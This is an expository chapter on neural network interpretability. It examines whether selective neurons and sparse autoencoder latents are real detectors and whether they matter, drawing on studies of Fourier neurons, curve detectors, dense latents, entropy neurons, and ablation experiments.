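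He and colleagues also trained a network with 512 neurons on P = 23, then replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive. A neuron that had been silent on about half of the pairs was now active on almost all of them, yet the network still got every sum right. The share of inputs that activate these neurons can therefore roughly double without harming the computation.

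Training doesn't always produce such tidy neurons, as the 79 that Nanda and colleagues left out of their replacement test illustrate. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with just one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

### Narrow in which variable?

A neuron with frequency 14 looks messy if we plot its response against the numbers from 0 to 112, because it rises and falls 14 times. If we instead count in eights, wrapping around after 112, the 14 peaks merge into one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reordering to compare neurons from several types of network. After reordering, neurons that had seemed to belong to different algorithms looked alike. Each was active over one stretch of the circle of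 reordered numbers, even though its activity was spread broadly over the numbers in their usual order.

Modular multiplication is a more striking example. Earlier researchers had looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order and concluded that networks needed every frequency. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that they had used the wrong order. When P is prime, every number from 1 to P − 1 is a power of some fixed number modulo P, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, and the fifth power of 3 is 5. This is also the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7.

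Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication with P = 113 and counted the neurons with more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency. With the numbers in ordinary order, none of the 512 neurons qualified. When he arranged the numbers by exponent, 496 of the same neurons did.

Almost any unit will look tidy to someone who is free to invent a variable for it, which was also a worry with the cat-and-car neuron. Nguyen's ordering is less open to this worry because it follows from the arithmetic of the task and was not fitted to the neurons. The same ordering works for all 496 neurons. He also found the same pattern for ten different primes and in about 80% of the training runs with P = 113.

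In image networks, no arithmetic suggests the right variable, so researchers have to guess one and test it. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier from the last section. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on their responses. Because a curve can be the edge of a plate, a wheel or a cup, the neurons presumably have low class selectivity, although they are narrowly tuned to orientation. Their activity is also fairly sparse. The neuron the team studied most closely is active in only 11% of cases, so it responds to many kinds of object but in few places in an image.

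Many of the images that most activate this neuron show clocks, so the team tested whether it was detecting clocks or curves by drawing simple curves with no object attached. Some of these drawings activated the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Most of the neuron's activations are weak, and few of the images that cause weak activations contain obvious curves. But when the team weighted images by how strongly they activated the neuron, those with clear or imperfect curves made up 55% of the total, and some of the rest contained curves that Cammarata had missed.

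*Curve Circuits* (2021) used the algorithm found in the network's weights to build artificial curve neurons by hand, and these responded to drawn curves approximately as the originals did. The original neurons did not cover every orientation, and Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps.

Orientation can be the wrong variable too. A neuron in the next layer up seems to detect curves that face upwards, but it also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. The images that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles, though they say this is partly a judgement call.

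### Latents active on a tenth of all tokens

Some sparse autoencoder latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, even though training favours sparse activity. Researchers have often suspected that these "dense" latents are a fault of the training method, and some have added penalties to get rid of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in Gemma 2 2B, counting a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

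Each latent adds to the reconstruction along a fixed direction. The team took an autoencoder trained on the model's last layer and removed the part of the model's activity that lay along the dense latents' directions. They then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they trained another after removing the directions of an equal number of latents that weren't dense. With two dictionary sizes, the new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, as their number levelled off early.

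So dense latents depend on something particular in the model's activity, and an autoencoder doesn't produce them from just any data. The experiment doesn't show whether each one represents a single feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy sums of several sparse features. Others may cover the right directions as a group, with no single latent aligned with a feature of the model.

The autoencoder also affects how dense its latents look. Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analysed the simplest case, an autoencoder that has to represent a single changing quantity with latents that can't go below zero. If the quantity is away from its minimum less than half the time, the best solution uses one latent. Otherwise it uses two that point in opposite directions.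 For example, a model might represent its position in a text at every token, and the autoencoder would then need one latent for "early" and another for "late". Each latent would be active on only part of the text, even though the model represents position throughout. Activation frequency therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, and it can understate how broad the underlying feature is.

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six types with automated tests.

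| Type | Test for membership |
|---|---|
| Position | Correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Meaningful word | Activity is fairly predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Null space | More than a fifth of its input weights lie in directions that barely affect the token scores |
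| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes produced by steering go the intended way |
| Principal component | Its direction is close to the one along which the model's activity varies most |

The position latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common in the early layers, while those that track the whole text occur throughout the model. Inserting extra line breaks did not change one paragraph latent's pattern, so that latent seems to follow the actual structure of the text. The description of the meaningful-word latents is less convincing. Many score about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, so the description is useful but leaves many errors.

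The alphabet latents are the easiest to describe, as long as we look at their outputs. They concern the first letter of the next token, so the tokens on which they are active may have nothing obvious in common. A latent for the letter R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 output tokens start with R. Seven examples that Sun and colleagues list are active on 11% to 16% of tokens, and between 91% and 99% of their top tokens share a first letter. The same layer also has much rarer latents for longer beginnings. One for "br" is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and 91% of its top tokens start with B. The R latent is active about 27 times as often, but its description is just as simple, and a slightly larger share of its top tokens start with the same letter.

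Together, the six types account for less than half of the dense latents. They cover more in the last layer, where 20% of the dense latents are alphabet latents and another 40% are null-space latents. But assigning a latent to a type doesn't always explain it. The null-space and principal-component tests only show where a latent's direction lies, and the principal-component latents have no obvious meaning.

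### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Null-space latents look very hard to interpret. The tokens that activate them have no obvious common feature, and the tokens they promote are mostly odd ones that rarely appeared in training. Earlier work on neurons made clear what some of these latents do. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that had unusually large output weights but hardly changed any token's score directly. It was odd that these weights had stayed large, because this model's training discourages large weights.

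GPT-2 Small produces its output by turning a list of 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions in that list have almost no effect on the scores, and the unusual neurons write almost entirely along those directions. But a normalization layer first divides the whole list by its standard deviation. When one of these neurons is strongly active, it increases the standard deviation, so the layer divides by a larger number. This shrinks everything else in the list, so all the token scores shrink too.

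Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron's activity doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The same token is still the most likely, but the prediction is less certain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, so researchers call these units entropy neurons.

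Stolfo and colleagues tested the explanation by fixing neurons at their mean activation, first with the normalization layer working as usual and then with its divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

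One of these neurons seems to keep GPT-2 Small from being overconfident. When a passage repeats, the model can usually predict each next token with near certainty, and the neuron's activity changes substantially. The researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. When they capped the neuron's activity during the repeat at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and prevents very large losses on confident wrong ones. "Makes the model less certain" is a short description that holds across all kinds of text, but reading the tokens that activate the neuron would not reveal it.

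The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Such a neuron affects the whole vocabulary, but one number per token, its frequency, is enough to describe the effect.

Sun and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Gemma's dense latents. One pair's activity closely tracks the entropy of the model's output. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but by much less when the team froze the normalization. However, removing some of the other null-space latents had almost no effect, so this mechanism explains only some of these latents.

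### Latents whose meaning seems to change with the text

Researchers found many of the simple rules for dense latents only because they already suspected what to look for, and most of the unexplained dense latents may have no simple rule. It is also harder to start from the activations when a latent is active on a third of all tokens, since almost any text will supply examples. Still, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found no correlation between how often latents were active and how well their descriptions predicted their activity. Some of the best-described latents were rare, though, including one for a raised diaphragm that was active on 0.03% of samples.

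Context-binding latents, found in Gemma's middle layers, are the most puzzling type that Sun and colleagues describe. They stay active over long stretches of text, and when the topic changes, activity often switches from one member of an opposite pair to the other. In one document, one latent in a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, the first was active on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

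A language model had the same difficulty describing the first latent. It produced specific labels, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", when given five examples from a single document, but vague ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", when the five examples came from different documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair works like a temporary register, marking which of the current text's main ideas is active without representing any fixed idea.

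They tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activity while it writes. They gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a document and had it continue the text three times: once normally, and once steered towards each latent in the pair, at twice the strength that latent had shown in the document. A second language model, given phrases that had activated each latent, classified each continuation by which set it resembled, or as unclear. When steering changed the classification, the change was in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair and 76.5% for another.

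Repeating the judging with phrases from other documents raised the share of unclear verdicts for the 11 highest-scoring pairs from 2–5% to 53–80%. So steering reliably brings back an idea from the current document, but examples from other documents usually don't help anyone recognise it.

But we would expect this from some very abstract features as well as from a register. Suppose one latent represented "the main subject" and its partner "the surrounding circumstances". Steering towards the first would bring up the casino in one document and healthcare in another, and a judge shown examples about the casino would find a continuation about healthcare unclear. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general feature that is hard to put into words.

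A stricter test would be to predict which of two topics in a new document each latent will mark, before measuring any activity. If the pair tracks a fixed abstract feature, someone who has found the right description of it should be able to make these predictions consistently. If the pair is a register that assigns topics arbitrarily, no description will do better than chance, even though the latents still distinguish the two topics within each document.

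## Does a highly selective unit detect what it is named after?

Gemma's context-binding latents are hard to name, but many other units seem easy to name. If nearly all the images that most activate a unit show lamps, people call it a lamp detector. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues formalized this practice for image networks. They took the 60 images that most activated a unit, asked people what the relevant part of each image showed, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% showed the same kind of object.

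Calling the unit a lamp "detector" suggests that it is active when there is a lamp and inactive when there isn't. The top 60 images are little evidence for either claim, because they leave out every lamp that activates the unit weakly or not at all and every other object that activates it moderately.

### The butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked at the rest of the range. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and recorded how 5,210 units in the three layers before the output (conv5, fc6 and fc7) responded to them.

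Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like a monarch butterfly detector. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, so its precision (the share of images above a threshold that belong to the class) is 0.98. Its class selectivity is 0.92 and its average activation for monarchs is 39.2, which together imply an average of about 1.6 for all other images.

But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, and the other 1,182 are spread over the unit's whole activation range. Seventy-two of them don't activate it at all. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, shows examples from the bottom, middle and top of the range, and all are recognisable as monarchs. The unit is also active on about 17% of all the images, nearly all of which show something else. In the table, recall is the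 share of monarchs above the threshold.

| Threshold for unit 1199 | Images above it | Monarchs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 60 | 59 | 98% | 5% |
| Any activity at all | 124,802 | 1,169 | 0.9% | 94% |

No unit did much better. Perfect precision requires a threshold above the unit's strongest response to any other class. The best recall at that threshold was 0.08, for another monarch unit in fc7. At least one picture of something else activated that unit more than 92% of the monarch pictures did.

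Class selectivity was even less reliable than the top images. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. These units output zero for most images, so their average activation across all other classes is tiny, and even a modest average for one class produces a high score. A unit that responded to a single photograph of a maypole and to nothing else would get a perfect score for maypoles. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

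### Why almost every alarm is false

For each unit, Gale and colleagues also found the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness:

informedness = recall − false-alarm rate

They define the false-alarm rate in their methods as the share of images from other classes that activate the unit above the threshold. The best unit in the study, again for monarchs, had an informedness of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect, yet they report a false-alarm rate of over 99% for it.

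Those two figures can't both be right under that definition. Since recall can't exceed 1, an informedness of 0.91 means that the false-alarm rate is at most 9%. The "over 99%" is the share of images above the threshold that aren't monarchs, as Gale and colleagues explain in the next sentence. They use the term the same way for unit 1199, whose "false alarm rate" of 0.02 means that one of its top 60 images isn't a monarch. Under the earlier definition, the rate would be one in 720,295, the total number of images of other things.

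A unit can do well on the first quantity and badly on the second because monarchs are rare. Suppose the best unit is above its threshold for all 1,241 monarchs and for 9% of the other images. That makes about 64,800 false alarms, so monarchs account for less than 2% of the images above the threshold. (The reported figure of over 99% is slightly higher than these counts allow, but the conclusion is the same.) If half the images in the collection were monarchs, they would account for 92% of the images above the same threshold.

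This is the base-rate effect, and it is especially severe for units with specific names. To detect 90% of the monarchs in this collection and have monarchs make up at least half of the images it responds to, a unit can respond to no more than about 0.16% of the other images. A unit named "insect" could make many more mistakes and still meet the same standard, because the collection contains more insects.

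The results for later networks were similar. Gale and colleagues examined units that an automated method called Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors because they were active in parts of images that overlapped with buses. One such unit, in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes, was active on 99% of bus pictures but also on 64% of the others. Its average activation was far higher for buses (132 against 16), so it carries information about them, but fewer than half of the 100 images that activated it most were labelled as buses. The test may slightly understate how selective the units are, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, and a street scene labelled "traffic light" may well contain a bus.

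### Asking people what they see

Researchers can also name a unit in an image network without searching through photographs. In activation maximisation, a second network generates images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues made 100 such images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and showed each set to five or six people. The 333 participants said whether the images in a set had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, what it was.

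| Layer | Units where at least 80% of people saw a common object | Names matching the unit's most selective class |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 4.3% | 0% |
| fc6 | 3.1% | 19% |
| Output | 59.3% | 95% |

People mostly agreed on the names, so the names weren't just guesses. But in the hidden layers, the names seldom matched the class with the highest selectivity score. For one unit in conv5, everyone saw dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but its most selective class was "monitor". The 0% figure is unreliable because it is based on only about 11 units, 4.3% of the 256 in conv5.

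The study is better evidence that the units are not object detectors than that they are uninterpretable. The researchers told participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 would presumably have failed this test, though they are among the best-understood neurons in any image network.

### The same neuron in different texts

With language models, even the choice of text can change a unit's name. The standard example is the BERT neuron that seemed to detect questions about songs on Quora and historical events with dates on Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that sentences from their four sources lie in largely separate regions of BERT's internal space, separate enough for a simple classifier to tell the sources apart. The sentences that most activate a neuron therefore come from a different region in each source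 and suggest a different name for the neuron.

The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest took up 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. A single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But removing these outliers didn't make the illusion go away. Some of it may come from the annotators, because one reported an average of 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

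Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the whole range of activations. They sorted the sentences from each source into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether each common word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single source, this held for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs changed in the same direction in all four sources. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT's neurons do have some consistent meaning, though it is very hard to see in ten sentences.

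### Testing written descriptions

A written description of a neuron can be wrong because the neuron is inactive on inputs that fit the description or active on inputs that don't. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked for both errors. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 best-scoring explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. These explanations came from the same project as the 1.7% base rate used earlier.

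For each explanation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of them. They then searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and only 50% of these fitted the explanation. They call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of how Gale and colleagues use the terms. A neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one for four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003".

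These explanations were supposed to be the best of 300,000. Their high scores came from a test with only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show how such a test can miss errors. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about 2001, but five random excerpts will almost never contain that year, so the explanation will probably get a perfect score. Among the 300 neurons, higher scores didn't go with better results on the new test (correlation −0.1), though all 300 had high scores to begin with. The new test is strict in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak.

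Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They swapped activations this way in groups of neurons, using tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones, except on tasks about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had far more effect.

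So the model did have neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the explanations were a poor way to find them. But the team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. Even an accurately named neuron may be only one of hundreds that contribute to a task.

### Descriptions for the whole range

A later paper, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, shows why so many tests miss these errors. It applies two checks to 18 ways of scoring a description. One removes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too specific. The other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too general. A useful score should get worse in both checks, but only five of the 18 reliably did, including ordinary correlation across all inputs. Scores based only on the top inputs never revealed the extra labels. Scores based on a mix of top and random inputs, like the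 GPT-4 scores, also failed.

Most of these failures occurred with rare concepts. In simulations of units active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except the one that used only top inputs could detect the extra labels. Below 10%, more scores failed as the units became active on fewer inputs. The common tests are therefore least able to detect an overly general name when a unit is narrowly tuned, which is when people feel most confident about naming it.

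Human judges have trouble with rare concepts too. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether a described concept was present in images from a neuron's whole range. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, that error rate produces about 130 false sightings for every real one. To deal with this, the team chose the most informative images and weighed the workers' answers against how likely the concept was to begin with, which cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The descriptions that did best overall were weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which suggests that a single noun leaves out a lot of what these neurons respond to.

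In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured misses by sparse autoencoder latents without using descriptions. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Most latents of Gemma 2 2B scored well. But of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain the misses, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

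One known cause of missed detections is that training favours sparse activity. An autoencoder may have one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, and it can reduce activity by leaving the mathematics latent off whenever the algebra latent is on. The mathematics latent's top examples then all look like mathematics, but it misses algebra. Larger dictionaries have more of these specialised latents, and Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow.

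They also found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how often a latent is active and how reliably it responds to similar texts. So among the latents they could test, a rarely active one is no more likely than a common one to detect what it is named after. They had to leave out 79% of the latents in this autoencoder, including the very rarest.

Several descriptions may cover a neuron's activation range when one can't. Avrahamy and colleagues split a neuron's weights into up to 50 components, each concentrated on a few vocabulary tokens, and described each component separately. The components scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on a measure of how much of the neuron's activation range they explain, compared with 0.20 for chance and 0.36 to 0.49 for components taken from sparse autoencoders. In direct comparisons, the combined descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions written from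 the inputs that activate the neuron most. This improvement requires giving up the short label that made the neuron seem interpretable.

### How much should we ask of a detector?

Perfect detection is a very strict test. Even AlexNet's output units fail it, so the butterfly unit's failure is weak evidence that selective units don't mean much. The output layer has one unit for each class, which training pushes to be active for that class and no other. Gale and colleagues measured these units before the final step that turns their activations into probabilities. The goldfinch unit, one of the best, had a recall of 8.4% at perfect precision, hardly better than the 8% of the monarch unit in fc7.

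Yet AlexNet classified every one of these images correctly, because it compares the 1,000 output units on a single image, not one unit's activity across different images. A photograph of a goldfinch only has to activate the goldfinch unit more than any of the other 999. The output unit is still a better detector than the hidden one in other respects, since almost all goldfinches activate it fairly strongly.

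Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One could reserve the word for units like those Bowers and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, where every member of a category activates the unit more than any non-member does, or require only that the unit respond to most members of the category and that most of what it responds to belong to the category. They think that 8% recall is too low under any sensible definition, and that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in pictures of monarchs than in other pictures.

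Such a unit can still be very useful to the network. By the counts in the table, any activity in unit 1199 multiplies the odds that the image shows a monarch by about 5.5. An activation strong enough to rank in the top 60 multiplies them by roughly 34,000, though this estimate depends on a single false alarm. Later layers receive the size of the activation, so they can give strong responses more weight.

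They can also combine units. The unit with an informedness of 0.91 multiplies the odds of a monarch by at least 11 when it is above its threshold. If the odds start at about 1 to 580, a monarch is still unlikely when one such unit is above its threshold, but four with independent errors would raise the odds to about 25 to 1. Real units surely share many errors, because an orange flower that activates one will probably activate others. A network would therefore need more than four units, but fc6 alone has 4,096.

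A unit that fails as a monarch detector can still be interpretable. ImageNet has only 1,000 labels, and "monarch" may be the closest one to whatever unit 1199 responds to. But a new name would have to pass the same kind of test as the V-shape account of the cat-and-car neuron. If the name is "orange and black", for example, most of the 72 monarchs that don't activate the unit should have hidden or washed-out colours.

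## Does a narrowly tuned unit matter to what the network does?

Even if we named unit 1199 perfectly, we would only know what activates it. To find out what AlexNet uses the unit for, we would also have to look at how its activity affects later layers.

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) showed early on, in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, how much a unit's tuning can differ from its role in the network. They trained a small network to work out how a surface curves from its shading. *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), an earlier account of the work, describes a network with 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. After training on 2,000 images of curved surfaces under varying light, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

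Most of the hidden units responded best to bars or edges at a particular angle, much like cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists generally took to be edge detectors. But Lehky and Sejnowski had kept sharp boundaries out of the training images, so the network had no edges to detect. The outgoing connections showed that some units carried information about the direction in which the surface curved most, and others about whether it was convex or concave. Lehky and Sejnowski call the pattern of outgoing connections a unit's projective field, by analogy with the receptive field that describes its inputs.

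An experimenter who tested these units with bars and edges would have described their tuning correctly but misidentified their function. The projective fields were easy to read because the researchers had decided in advance what each output unit would represent. In a deeper network, most of a hidden unit's outgoing connections lead to other hidden units whose meaning is just as unclear, so researchers usually change the unit's activity and measure the effect on the final output.

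### Removing selective units one at a time

Morcos and colleagues held one unit at a time at zero in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They recorded how much the loss on test images rose, then compared that increase with the unit's class selectivity using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

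More selective units did not clearly matter more in any of the three networks. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, where selectivity was higher, there was no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

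Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful. If so, studying a network through its most selective units could be misleading. They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes. A curve neuron would probably count as unselective on their measure, so the result doesn't show that units tuned to particular features are unimportant.

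In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues removed single units from networks and measured the change in accuracy on each class. One network was a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing a single unit from conv5 never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but for more than half of the units it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

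Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will always do badly by chance, but chance would not explain the link between a bed unit and bedrooms. The team also removed random mixtures of units, which hurt the worst-hit class less than removing single units did.

The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to hurt the worst-hit class. Selectivity was less good at predicting which class that would be. A model that used each unit's selectivity scores for all the classes picked the right one for 38% of units, which is far better than chance.

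### Why overall accuracy hides rare units

Both results can be true because a unit that is rarely active can change overall accuracy only slightly. Suppose a unit is active on 0.1% of test images and outputs exactly zero on the rest. Setting it to zero changes nothing on the other 99.9%, so overall accuracy can change by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the test set has 1,000 equally common classes, that 0.1% could be exactly the images of one class. Removing the unit could then take the network's accuracy on that class from 100% to zero, while overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points.

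More generally, for a unit with activation frequency p and a test set with C equally common classes,

largest possible drop in overall accuracy = p

largest possible drop for one class = the smaller of 1 and p × C

Removing a unit that is active on half of the images could lower overall accuracy by up to 50 points. Ranking units by their effect on overall accuracy therefore favours broadly tuned units, even if each narrowly tuned unit is essential to its own class. For example, removing the bed unit lowers accuracy by an average of 0.2 points across 365 classes. Summed over those classes, the drop is 73 points, about half of which comes from youth hostels and bedrooms.

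Loss has no such ceiling, because a single confident mistake can add a lot to it, but averaging also dilutes the effect of removing a unit. If removing a unit raises the loss by 5 on one image in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.005.

The limit on overall accuracy holds only if the unit is fixed at zero. Fixing it at its mean would also slightly change its activity on the 99.9% of images where it was silent. This may be partly why fixing units at their means did more harm than fixing them at zero in Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

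This arithmetic applies more to sparse activity than to class selectivity. Unit 1199 has a class selectivity of 0.92 but is active on about 17% of images, so removing it could in principle lower accuracy by up to 17 points. The digit network had only ten classes, so removing even a unit that was active for a single digit could have lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Yet many highly selective units in that network had almost no effect when Morcos and colleagues removed them, and infrequent activity can't explain that.

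### Redundant units

A more likely explanation is that several units carry the same information. Suppose three units each add 1 to a network's score for "lighthouse" whenever a lighthouse appears, and a score of 1 is enough for that answer to win. Removing any one unit leaves a score of 2, so the answer stays the same, but removing all three makes the network miss every lighthouse. Single-unit ablation would give each unit an importance of zero, although the network needs at least one of them to recognise lighthouses.

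Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit in conv5 did the most further damage to a chosen class. The class lost an average of about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, whereas removing as many random units made almost no difference. A class therefore depends on a fairly small group of units, and ablating only one can understate the group's importance.

How redundant the units are depends partly on training. A method called dropout switches off units at random during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information to several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to conv5, removing a single unit from that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class. Dropout lowered the network's overall accuracy by only 2 points. Fewer of the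 layer's units matched a human-labelled concept, so dropout seems to have spread the information across units as well as copying it.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found features that several units represented redundantly. Some units in its networks mattered to most classes, while others mattered only to particular classes or not at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews such experiments and reports similarly mixed evidence. Amjad and colleagues confirmed that selectivity doesn't predict the damage from removing one unit, but when they removed many units together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial. Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, and the network could still label sentiment almost as well.

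A small effect from removing one unit is weak evidence that its feature is unimportant. A large effect is more informative, but it depends on the value at which researchers fix the unit. Morcos and colleagues note that fixing a unit at a value it almost never takes could do drastic damage by itself. Fixing a unit at zero is less of a concern if its activity is sparse, because zero is then its usual value.

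### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded class selectivity. Penalising it raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% in a network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, and cut average selectivity in a CIFAR-10 network by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

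So image classifiers don't need as much class selectivity as they normally learn. But a network trained in the normal way may still depend on the selective units it has, just as a hospital that could have hired only generalists may depend on its one heart surgeon. The experiments change how the whole network develops, so we can't infer from them what a particular unit does in an already trained network.

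These results also provide little evidence about sparse activity. Even when Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity strongly enough to harm accuracy, most units were active on at least 80% of images. The units had become more selective because they responded more strongly to some classes than to others.

In their review, Leavitt and Morcos propose a more informative way to test whether existing units that are selective for a feature matter. For curve neurons, researchers would remove them and check whether accuracy on round objects falls, and whether removing the most curve-selective neurons lowers it most. They would then remove a combination of many neurons that represents curves and check whether this does more damage than removing single neurons. Zhou and colleagues' experiments come close to the first half of this test, but with classes instead of features.

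### Describing units by their effects

In language models, the vocabulary projection makes a unit's effect on the output easier to inspect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of automatic description for neurons and sparse autoencoder latents. The first kind is based on the texts that most activate a unit, and the second on the tokens the unit promotes or suppresses. The team found those tokens either from the vocabulary projection or by amplifying the unit and seeing which token scores changed.

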